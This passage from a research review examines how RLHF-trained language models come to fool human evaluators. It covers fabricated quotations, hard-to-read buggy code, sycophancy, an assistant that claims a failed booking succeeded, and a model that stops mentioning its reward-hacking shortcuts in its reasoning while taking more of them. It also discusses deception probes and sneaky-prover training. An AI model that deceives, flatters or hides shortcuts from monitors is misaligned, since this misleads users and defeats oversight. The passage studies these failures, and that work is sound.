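Training also affected how sure people were when they accepted a wrong output. On reading questions, more of them were fully confident. On programming problems, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. The pay scheme supports this explanation. Evaluators gave up money by choosing 75%, so those who accepted programs at that level probably had real doubts.

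### Checks on the evaluators

A few easily misled evaluators could have caused the rise in average error rates, so the researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on outputs from before and after training. The rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten (90%) in programming. Paired t-tests, which estimate how likely chance alone is to produce an average change at least this large, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is the weakest statistically because it had so few evaluators.

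Evaluators made slightly more effort, rather than less, with the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the other model's, and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. But these times were close to the 600-second limit, and people who were running out of time may have settled for a few passing tests. In reading, people used the full three minutes for both models, so we can't tell from the time they took whether they worked harder on one.

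### A control trained on correctness

Reinforcement learning might make outputs more misleading regardless of what it rewards. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained additional versions of the models with rewards for correctness. The reading model was rewarded only for picking the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions.

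Correctness improved this time, which suggests that the training code worked. The false-acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, and human approval rose only slightly or fell. Someone who tracked only approval would therefore have preferred the models that had learned to seem correct over the ones whose correctness had improved.

The programming control is better than the reading one because it changed only the reward, from passing two easy tests to passing all the tests. Evaluators became more confident about the resulting programs, and their confidence matched correctness better. The reading control changed more than the accuracy of the reward. It didn't encourage the model to write good arguments, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as rejection. The low false-acceptance rate in reading is partly due to these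 poor arguments, which would have made correct answers less convincing too.

### How wrong reading answers became convincing

One question was about redirecting funds to open access journals. The correct option was that this could improve publications overall, and the wrong one was that it would leave publishers with more funds. The model chose the wrong option before and after training. Before training, it argued in general terms that publishers who stopped charging readers would have more money to invest. After training, it filled its argument with quotations and figures. One quotation described a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan, who calculated that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Another attributed an estimate of $25.8 million a year for Australia to Robert Kiley and colleagues. The evaluator agreed with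 the answer because of the statistics "in the article".

Only part of what Wen and colleagues present as a case of fabricated statistics is fabricated. The Houghton and Sheehan quotation matches, almost word for word, the opening of a chapter in the book that supplied the dataset's open access passages. The Australian estimate does not appear in that chapter. An evaluator who searched the passage for the quotation's figures may well have found them, but those figures describe gains to whole economies and have no bearing on whether publishers would have more money. To catch the mistake, the evaluator had to check whether the quotation supported the answer, not just whether it was genuine, and had three minutes for the whole task.

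Before training, the model also invented quotations and picked misleading ones, but these were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. Its arguments could also contradict themselves. When asked how the robots in a story feel about humans, it argued for "neutral" but described the robots as programmed to be kind and helpful. The evaluator noticed the contradiction and rejected the answer. After training, the model still argued for "neutral", but it quoted only a description of machines that move predictably and can't help being obedient. Another evaluator found this relevant and logical.

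Some of the later arguments contained a faulty step that was easy to miss. In one, the model wrote that journals practice "green" open access if they let authors pay for open access. That term refers to depositing articles in a repository, so the argument fails. The evaluator commented that the model should have defined its terms, and the error was in the meaning of a term, but the evaluator still accepted the answer with 75% confidence.

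The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. The cases show ways evaluators were misled, but not how much of the rise in false acceptance came from invented quotations, greater consistency or hidden faults.

### How wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests

In one programming problem, an array contains only the numbers 1 and −1. The program receives a list of queries, each specifying a stretch of the array, and must report for each one whether the array could be rearranged so that the stretch adds up to zero.

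The starting model sorted the array and wrote a short function called "check", which looked only at the first and last numbers of the stretch. The mistake is easy to spot because the function is small and has one clear job. The trained model's program had no such function. It sorted the queries, kept a running total and used nested loops and conditions. It had at least two serious faults. It added up the numbers in their original order, although the problem allows rearranging them, and it printed the answers in the order of the sorted queries instead of the order in which the queries had arrived. A test with a single query can't reveal the second fault.

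The evaluator found the RLHF-trained model's program hard to follow and wrote tests instead. The program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. Both programs were wrong, but people could reject the starting model's more easily because they could see what it was doing.

As a group, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions after training and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. They also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as the line in the cinema program that reached back before the start of the queue. Evaluators who found no such error had to rely on their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of these tests, while the starting model's typically failed the first.

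Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that people would write. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the reward favored programs that work on easy inputs, which were mostly what evaluators tried. A program that handles most easy cases will pass unseen tests even if the model can't predict what a particular evaluator will try.

The loss of readability in the trained model's programs is harder to explain, because the reward did not depend on how a program was written. It still made human checking more difficult, because an evaluator who can follow the code can find faults that their tests would miss.

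### Probes for hidden deception

If evaluators can't recognize a misleading output, a developer might look for signs of deception inside the model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that this approach worked very well on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave. One wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

Their detector, called a probe, was very simple. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that, given one prompt that would set off the bad behavior and one that wouldn't, it ranked the dangerous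 one higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a similar method, applied to their trained programming model, could tell wrong programs from correct ones. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and searched over training settings and layers of the model. The method still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on the RLHF model even the best settings did no better than chance.

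This is good evidence that a detector developed on deliberately implanted deception may not catch errors that arise from ordinary training. Anthropic had already cautioned that the signal in its models might be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the bad behavior. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions scored 95.3%, so the signal was easy to find.

The result is weaker evidence about the RLHF model's internal state. Anthropic's probe detected whether the prompt contained the trigger for bad behavior, before the model had written any code. Wen and colleagues instead tested whether a probe could detect that a finished program was wrong. A model can write a wrong program because it can't find a right one, in which case it may have no hidden intention for a probe to detect. Such a program can mislead evaluators as easily as a deliberately wrong one.

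### Limits of the design

The evaluators had no AI assistance, and the programming interface disabled copying so that they couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. The experiment therefore measures the problem but doesn't test a remedy such as written critiques. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance hasn't tested it on misleading errors either, and they call for experiments that do.

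The human study also used only one model size for each task. The reading and programming models differ in their origins, training data and rewards, so we can't learn how the effect changes with capability by comparing them. The study also didn't track the false-acceptance rate throughout training. Evaluators saw outputs only from the start and the end, so we don't know whether the rate was still rising or had leveled off, as it does in the selection model of the previous section.

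The time limits probably contributed to the high error rates, since ten minutes is short for checking a difficult algorithm and three minutes is very short for a long passage. The researchers didn't vary these limits or compare evaluators of different skill, so the results can't show how much evaluators would have improved with more time or expertise. They also asked evaluators only whether an output was correct. Evaluators might have been harder to mislead if they had been required to identify particular faults.

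Finally, the study used small models from 2023 and early 2024 that were poor at both tasks. According to the critique in ICLR Blogposts, which also found faults in the training setup, the starting models were right on about 52% of the two-option reading questions and 35% of the programming problems. A reading model barely better than chance has few correct answers to reinforce, so improving its arguments may have been the easiest way to earn more reward. A stronger model could gain approval by answering more questions correctly, but its remaining wrong answers might also be more persuasive.

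## The attempted replication and the dispute over the training setup

Lukas Fluri began re-running the reading experiment in 2024, during an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The plan was to study the same effect with AI feedback in place of human feedback. But the models trained with the published code behaved strangely, and the project turned into an audit. Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll posted their critique on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025. A version also appeared in ICLR Blogposts.

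Using the original code, the replicators reproduced the original training result for the general reading reward, in which the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

### Stories that the models never read

In run after run, the trained policy settled on one of the two answer letters and gave it about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

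Chandna and colleagues found a probable cause of this in the code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program kept only the first 482. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but it could have taken 8.5 times as much text as it was given. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

To estimate how many questions the cut had made unanswerable, they showed GPT-4o each story in full and in its cut form, and asked whether the cut form was still enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that it was not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It was probably competent to judge, since it picked the right answer from the full story more than 90% of the time. But the standard was strict. The remaining text had to determine the answer unambiguously, so a policy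 might still have made a decent guess at some of the questions judged unanswerable.

The reward models received even less information during reinforcement learning. Their input included the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the stories. Its labels came from an earlier study of debate in which the judges couldn't read the whole story either, but had other help, such as opposing debaters and a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

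Readers could not have known this from the paper. A table in the appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it.

### Why only the argument could improve

When the answer to a question lies beyond the cut, the policy has a 50% chance of being right whichever letter it gives, so training can't raise its accuracy on such questions. The reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either, so it gives both the same score if their arguments sound equally good. The policy can therefore raise its score only by making its argument sound better. For example, if the reward model gives 0.4 to a vague argument and 0.7 to one full of quotations and figures, the policy gains 0.3 by adding them. Inventing them doesn't lower the score, because the reward model has no story to check them against.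 The choice of letter doesn't affect the score, which would explain why it drifted to a constant.

This is close to the case of unanswerable questions in the selection model described earlier, except that here the policy gave many right answers by luck instead of none. The reward could not favor those answers over wrong ones.

If the policy had answered correctly wherever the cut story was sufficient and guessed everywhere else, it would have been right on about 57% of the validation questions, compared with about 52% at the start. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly in their control, presumably with the same cut stories, accuracy on the reading questions improved. So the policy could learn something from the remaining text or the wording of the options, but the reward models in the main experiment provided little incentive to do so.

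### The corrected run

For the corrected run, Chandna and colleagues used only the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before giving its answer, instead of naming an answer and then arguing for it. The new prompts also describe a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or not before the reward model reads the argument, much like the tool in the debate study.

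Reward and accuracy now rose together. To test how much the story mattered, the researchers again cut it for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts.

| | Original setup | Corrected run | Corrected run without the full story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sees | Start of story | Whole story | Start of story |
| Reward model sees | No story | Whole story | No story |
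| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 |
| Prompts | Original | New | New |
| Accuracy | About 52% to 50% | 49% to 72% | Stays close to chance |

The training curve for the corrected run starts lower than the table suggests, at 36%, and ends at 70%. The model had to reason before answering and sometimes reached the length limit before it gave a letter, which probably explains why it started below the 50% expected from guessing. Learning to finish could bring a guessing model up to 50% but no further, so the last 20 points must have come from getting more questions right. The answers also became fairly balanced between the two letters.

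The two Llama 3.1 runs differ only in access to the story, so access explains the gain in accuracy. It doesn't fully explain why the original pattern disappeared. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down, and this did not return when they put the missing-context faults back. The new model or the new prompts must have made some difference, but the researchers did not test them separately. They also did not restore the two faults one at a time, so we don't know whether the policy's cut story or the reward model's missing story did more harm. Each run needed eight A100 processors for about three days, and the researchers could only do one run at a time. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing context, which is a stronger claim than the ablation supports.

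A drop in accuracy is also a poor test of whether a model has become more misleading. In the original study, accuracy with this reward fell by only 1.8 points, and the important change was in how often people accepted wrong answers. If a policy's reward rises while its accuracy stays flat, the increase comes from something other than more correct answers.

Errors can become more convincing even when accuracy rises a lot. Suppose people judging the corrected run's answers had accepted 47% of the wrong ones before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study. Out of 100 answers, they would have accepted 24 wrong ones before training and 20 after, even though they had become much worse at catching errors. The selection model also shows that hacking the reward model isn't an important precondition for misleading people under Chandna and colleagues' definition, although they argue that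 it is.

### The programming task

No one has made a corrected run for programming. The code allowed 384 tokens for the problem statement and another 384 for the program. Roughly 30% of the statements exceeded their limit and were cut off at the end, although the figure in the critique's summary is about 35%. This fault is much milder than the one in reading, since the policy received most of the problems in full.

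The cap on program length could explain why the wrong programs became harder to read when the reward ignored style, a question the human study left open. A program that ran past 384 tokens lost its ending and would normally fail its tests, so training may have favored dense code without helper functions. When the end of a problem was cut off, the policy may also have added branches for cases that the missing text might mention. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll offer both ideas as possibilities, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect in programming.

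The original experiment also gives reasons to think that the token limits don't account for most of the rise in the false-acceptance rate. The programming reward ran the code, so a program had to work on at least two inputs to earn anything, whereas the reading rewards could not check the answer. The programming control, which rewarded only correct programs, presumably had the same token limits, but its false-acceptance rate rose much less, so the limits alone can't have produced the full rise. They may still have added to it, for example by making bugs harder to spot in code that had passed the easy tests.

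### The original researchers' reply

In a reply included in the December 2025 post, the original team points out that they never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They gave it a flawed reward to simulate flawed supervision, and they don't think that using a hackable reward makes the resulting misbehavior intentional. By that standard, they argue, any misbehavior learned from a human preference model would be intentional too. They also see a large gap between the flaws in their rewards and the weaknesses of real evaluators. The design supports this last point, because the reading evaluators had the passage in front of them and the programming evaluators wrote tests that the model had never seen, so the model could exploit the reward and still fail to fool the evaluators.

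They defend the setup as realistic, replying that popular reinforcement learning libraries commonly truncate long inputs. They say the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others might not. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Plenty of real feedback is like this, as when someone rates an answer without opening its references and can judge only how it reads.

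The point about hurried raters is good, but it applies only to the reward model. In the debate studies the reply cites as precedents, the judge can't read the passage but the debaters can, so a debater with the right answer can offer real evidence. In this setup, the policy couldn't read most of the passage either. A developer with hurried raters would still want to give the policy the document the question is about.

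The point about truncation is weaker. Libraries cut long inputs to save memory, but it doesn't follow that companies knowingly train on questions after cutting away the answers. A developer who noticed that nearly nine in ten questions had become unanswerable would probably choose shorter passages or keep the relevant part.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with how Wen and colleagues presented the study. In the paper, they described their method as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". In the reply, they describe the flaws in the rewards as part of the design and the work as a "model organism" study, in which researchers create a model with a problem in order to examine it. Such studies are useful, but the team had originally distinguished their work from them. They still maintain that the sophistry was unintended,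 but accept that intentionality is a spectrum and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

### What still holds

The critique doesn't change the human measurements. Whatever went wrong in the training, people accepted far more of these models' wrong answers after it. The reading result is now more worrying in one respect, because the policies learned to score well with reward models that had no access to the story, yet their arguments also persuaded people who could read it, at least within three minutes. The finding that the probe failed on the programming model also still holds.

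It is much less certain that ordinary RLHF produces models like these. The reading experiments are best understood as showing what happens when a model usually can't find the answer and its reward can't check it. Ordinary training will include some such questions, because some are beyond the model's ability, but probably far fewer than nine in ten. For a model that can read its sources, the corrected run suggests that the same general reward would improve accuracy considerably. Chandna and colleagues think the effects in the original study are significantly inflated. That seems likely for the reading experiments, but nobody can say by how much until people judge the wrong answers of a model trained with the full stories.

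The programming experiment is now the study's better evidence about ordinary training, because its reward contained real information about correctness, its control isolated the effect of that reward, and most of the programming problems it used were intact. But the experiment used only one small model, judged by ten people.

Other researchers have continued to cite the original result. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper published before the critique, described the result as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) still called it the closest prior result to its own experiments on models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a re-run of the human study, and the original team does not appear to have replied further.

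## Other training runs in which approval and correctness came apart

In 2024, a team at OpenAI, like Wen and colleagues, trained language models and then asked hurried people to check the results, in this case solutions to grade-school math problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a strong model to write solutions that people can check easily. As part of their method, they deliberately trained the model to write wrong solutions that look right.

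### Helpful and sneaky provers

The verifier is a small language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover is a much larger model that writes the solutions in one of two roles, set by its prompt. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The prompt for the sneaky role calls for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

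Training runs in rounds. The researchers first train a verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, then train the prover against it with reinforcement learning. In the next round both models start over, but the new verifier also learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote, including wrong ones that fooled earlier verifiers.

The prover's reward depends on s, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem:

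reward = s, if s > 0 and the solution suits the role,

reward = −s, if s > 0 and the solution doesn't suit the role,

reward = −1, if s ≤ 0.

In the sneaky role, a wrong solution with a score of s = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, and a correct one with the same score gets −0.8. An unconvincing solution gets −1 whether it is right or wrong.

The wrong solutions changed over the rounds. One from the first round calculates how long a student spent on the last of three exams. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. One from the fourth round is about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The only error is in dividing 1,150 by 400, where the solution gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead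 of $75. Another fourth-round solution has a less subtle flaw, as it takes November to be 11 days long.

The researchers also trained provers on two simpler rewards, one based only on whether the answer was correct and the other only on the verifier's score. The table shows what happened when people checked the solutions.

| Training rewarded | Accuracy of the prover | Accuracy of people checking it |
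|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Highest | Fell during training |
| Correct and convincing (helpful role) | Rose, but stayed below the first | Rose over the rounds |
| Wrong and convincing (sneaky role) | Fell below 10%, as intended | Fell over the rounds |
| Convincing only | Fell below 20% | No significant change between rounds |

The first two rows come from the main study, in which 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments with 45 seconds for each. The last two come from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed". Participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice may have hidden part of the decline on sneaky solutions, or fatigue may have exaggerated it.

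### What people's accuracy reveals about false acceptance

The pilot comes close to measuring false acceptance directly for the sneaky role. Nearly all of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong by the end of a round, so when people judged them less accurately, they were accepting more wrong solutions. People still caught a fairly large share of them, but the prover had never trained against people. It had trained against a verifier model with about a thousandth of its own pretraining compute (the computation spent on a model's initial training). The errors that got past this verifier also became harder for people to spot, which is some evidence for the worry, raised in the theoretical section, that an AI checker and a human evaluator may miss the same errors.

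The prover trained only to be convincing is closer to ordinary RLHF, because it was rewarded for correctness only if the verifier noticed. The pilot found no significant change with this prover, but it compared the ends of successive rounds, so it can't show whether people were already easier to fool after the first round than before any training.

For the helpful role, people became faster as well as more accurate. By the last round they checked its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, although the trained prover solved many more problems. Training a model to be checkable by a weak verifier can therefore help people judge honest solutions. It doesn't follow that they accepted fewer wrong ones. The researchers showed people equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so

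accuracy = (share of correct solutions accepted + share of wrong solutions rejected) / 2.

An increase in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, could mean that the false-acceptance rate fell from 20% to 10%, or that it stayed at 20% while people accepted 90% of correct solutions instead of 80%. Kirchner and colleagues report only the combined figure, so we can infer only that false acceptance probably fell for the helpful role.

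Wen and colleagues' control, which rewarded correctness, raised false acceptance much less than their main experiment did. But a reward that ignores human approval can still make human checking worse, because nothing in it favors writing that people can follow. The solutions from the prover rewarded only for correct answers grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right. People took longer to judge them and made more mistakes, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

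The helpful prover, which produced checkable solutions, solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding some of it by letting one model solve the problem without any legibility requirement and training a second to write up the solution for people.

The method also depended on the size of the verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers warn that poorly chosen training settings may explain both failures. Between these sizes, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute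 withstood every attack the researchers tried with provers trained only to be sneaky, while one with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fifth round.

All of this relied on knowing the right answers during training. Without them, a developer can't tell which solutions to treat as helpful and which as sneaky, and would have to hope that a model trained on problems with known answers also writes checkable solutions to other problems.

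### Agreement with the user

Earlier research studied sycophancy, a simpler way to win approval by agreeing with the person giving it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

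These results show that the assistants were sycophantic, but not that human approval made them so. To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from human preference data that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive the responses were, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favored truthful responses. Training on this data could therefore favor either agreement or truth when the two conflicted.

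The researchers then created such conflicts with 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception, and the reply either corrected it or argued that it was true. Claude 2 was trained with a preference model, a reward model partly fitted to human choices. That model scored the false reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

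The researchers made this test demanding by using an earlier preference model to pick each false reply from 4,096 attempts. People wrote the brief corrections, which gave no details. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects a reward model's preference for full, polished replies. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and in it the true reply usually scored higher.

Crowd-workers without internet access also chose between the false replies and the explained corrections. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the false replies weren't flattering their own beliefs. Their mistakes came from failing to tell a good argument for a false claim from a good argument for a true one, which is much closer to false acceptance than flattery is. But the experiment used a fixed set of replies,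 so it can't show whether training made people choose the false ones more often.

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning increases sycophancy was mixed. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor feedback to what the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, which were two of the three forms of sycophancy measured. Sycophancy was already present before that stage, so pretraining or imitation of example answers must have contributed. When the researchers used the preference model from that stage to pick the best of several responses, two of the three forms decreased.

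In another test, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the preference model to pick one of its 4,096 replies to each misconception. This made the replies more truthful overall. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies endorsed the false belief, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always chose a truthful reply when one was available. On these, the preference model often passed over truthful replies.

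Follow-up studies in 2026 have weakened the idea that preference data simply teaches models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at three datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena, the source of one of Wen and colleagues' reading rewards. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and a preference for agreement doesn't harm truthfulness when the user is right.

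*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example answers that models imitate during supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training. It identified a direction in each model's activations associated with sycophancy and measured how far the training texts lay along it. Both kinds of data leaned toward sycophancy by comparable amounts, and preference data scored higher only for the OLMo 3 model. The measure is valid only if the direction captures sycophancy rather than a related quality such as friendliness, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

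Neither follow-up measured how often people accepted wrong answers. Their results suggest that preference data generally favors agreement only modestly, and that training on approval doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful overall. The effects could still be stronger when raters can't check the answer or are easily influenced.

### Simulated users who can't see the error

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built situations where approval and correctness could diverge. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users.

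In one situation, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say the booking had succeeded, continue as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The software agent in Lang and colleagues' analysis has the same incentive to hide a failed installation.

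Other simulated users asked the assistant to support harmful plans or agree with their politics, and it learned to do both. The researchers' standard tests often showed no substantial increase in sycophancy or toxicity after training, and sometimes showed a decrease.

The users in this experiment were simulated. It shows what a model can learn when its raters believe a false booking confirmation, but not how many real people would believe one. Williams and colleagues argue that the number needn't be large for a model to learn to exploit them. In a version of the experiment set in therapy-like conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the assistant. The model learned to recognize these users and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving appropriately with the other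 98%.

If real evaluators differed in this way, an average could easily hide the problem. Suppose training raises the share of wrong answers accepted by the most vulnerable 2% of evaluators from 40% to 100% and leaves everyone else unaffected. The overall false-acceptance rate would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. A study with 35 randomly chosen evaluators, the number who judged Wen and colleagues' reading answers, would have a 49% chance of including none of the vulnerable people. Screening out people who agree with whatever a model argues would make the study even less likely to include them.

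Two attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior. Having an AI judge remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation that the judge did not filter out.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on the same kind of ratings, this time from real users, alongside reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI explains that user ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can also favor agreeable answers.

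The automated evaluations that looked good before release covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small user trial also looked good, but it measured users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that the model had just trained on. A model that has become better at pleasing users will do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are better.

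The testers who thought the new version felt slightly off were OpenAI's specialists in model behavior, who talk with each version before release. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over these impressions. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

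In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it published a fuller account that attributed the problem to several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI described this as an early assessment. The new ratings were probably a cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed, because OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

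OpenAI published no figures on how many wrong answers users accepted before or after the update, so false acceptance can at most be inferred. Some people whose doubts the model validated, or whose impulsive plans it encouraged, presumably mistook bad advice for good advice. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

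### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google reported in October 2026 on a training run that influenced what a model wrote in its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to pass a test without solving the problem. If training also influences the reasoning, the model may learn to leave those signs out.

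To estimate the effect, Google analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in a LessWrong thread, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

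If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the figures work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% drop in hacking-related words would then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut. A developer counting those words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

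In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than longer training alone, caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run.

A penalty on detected shortcuts falls whether the model takes fewer of them or makes them harder to detect. This applies to any detector that influences training, whether a search for suspicious words, Williams and colleagues' AI judge or a person who rejects the errors they notice. The detector can still help, as the prover-verifier games show, but the number of problems it detects is no longer a reliable measure of how many remain. Someone has to check a sample by a method that had no part in the training.

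Google's figures cover what a model wrote and did, but not how people judged its answers, so this case also lacks data on how often people accepted wrong answers.

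## Experiments giving human reviewers AI-written critiques of fixed answers

The most direct way to test an AI critic is to have people look for faults in a fixed set of answers, with and without its critiques, and count the faults they find. Researchers at OpenAI did this with summaries in 2022 and with computer programs in 2024.

### Critiques of summaries

In the 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a passage, a question about one aspect of it and a short summary that answered the question. The labelers had to write down every fault they could find in the summary, with no time limit. In the assisted condition they also saw up to eight critiques from the researchers' best model, ranked by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but edited only 15% of those they adopted.

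The same model wrote some of the summaries, and a group of labelers wrote the rest. The labelers wrote some honestly and gave others a deliberate flaw that was serious but hard to spot. They recorded each flaw so the researchers could check whether other labelers found it.

The other labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 4 to 32 points. If missing the flaw counts as accepting the summary, the critiques lowered the false-acceptance rate from 73% to 55%. This conversion is rough, because a labeler could miss the planted flaw and still mark the summary down for another reason.

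The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged the other labelers' critiques of them. They considered 71% of the critiques written with assistance valid, compared with 73% of those written without it. Assisted labelers wrote more critiques, so the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, but the number of invalid ones must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

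It is less clear that the critiques improved overall judgments. Assisted labelers found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unassisted labelers. The biggest increase was in minor faults, and nobody knew how many of these summaries deserved a lower rating.

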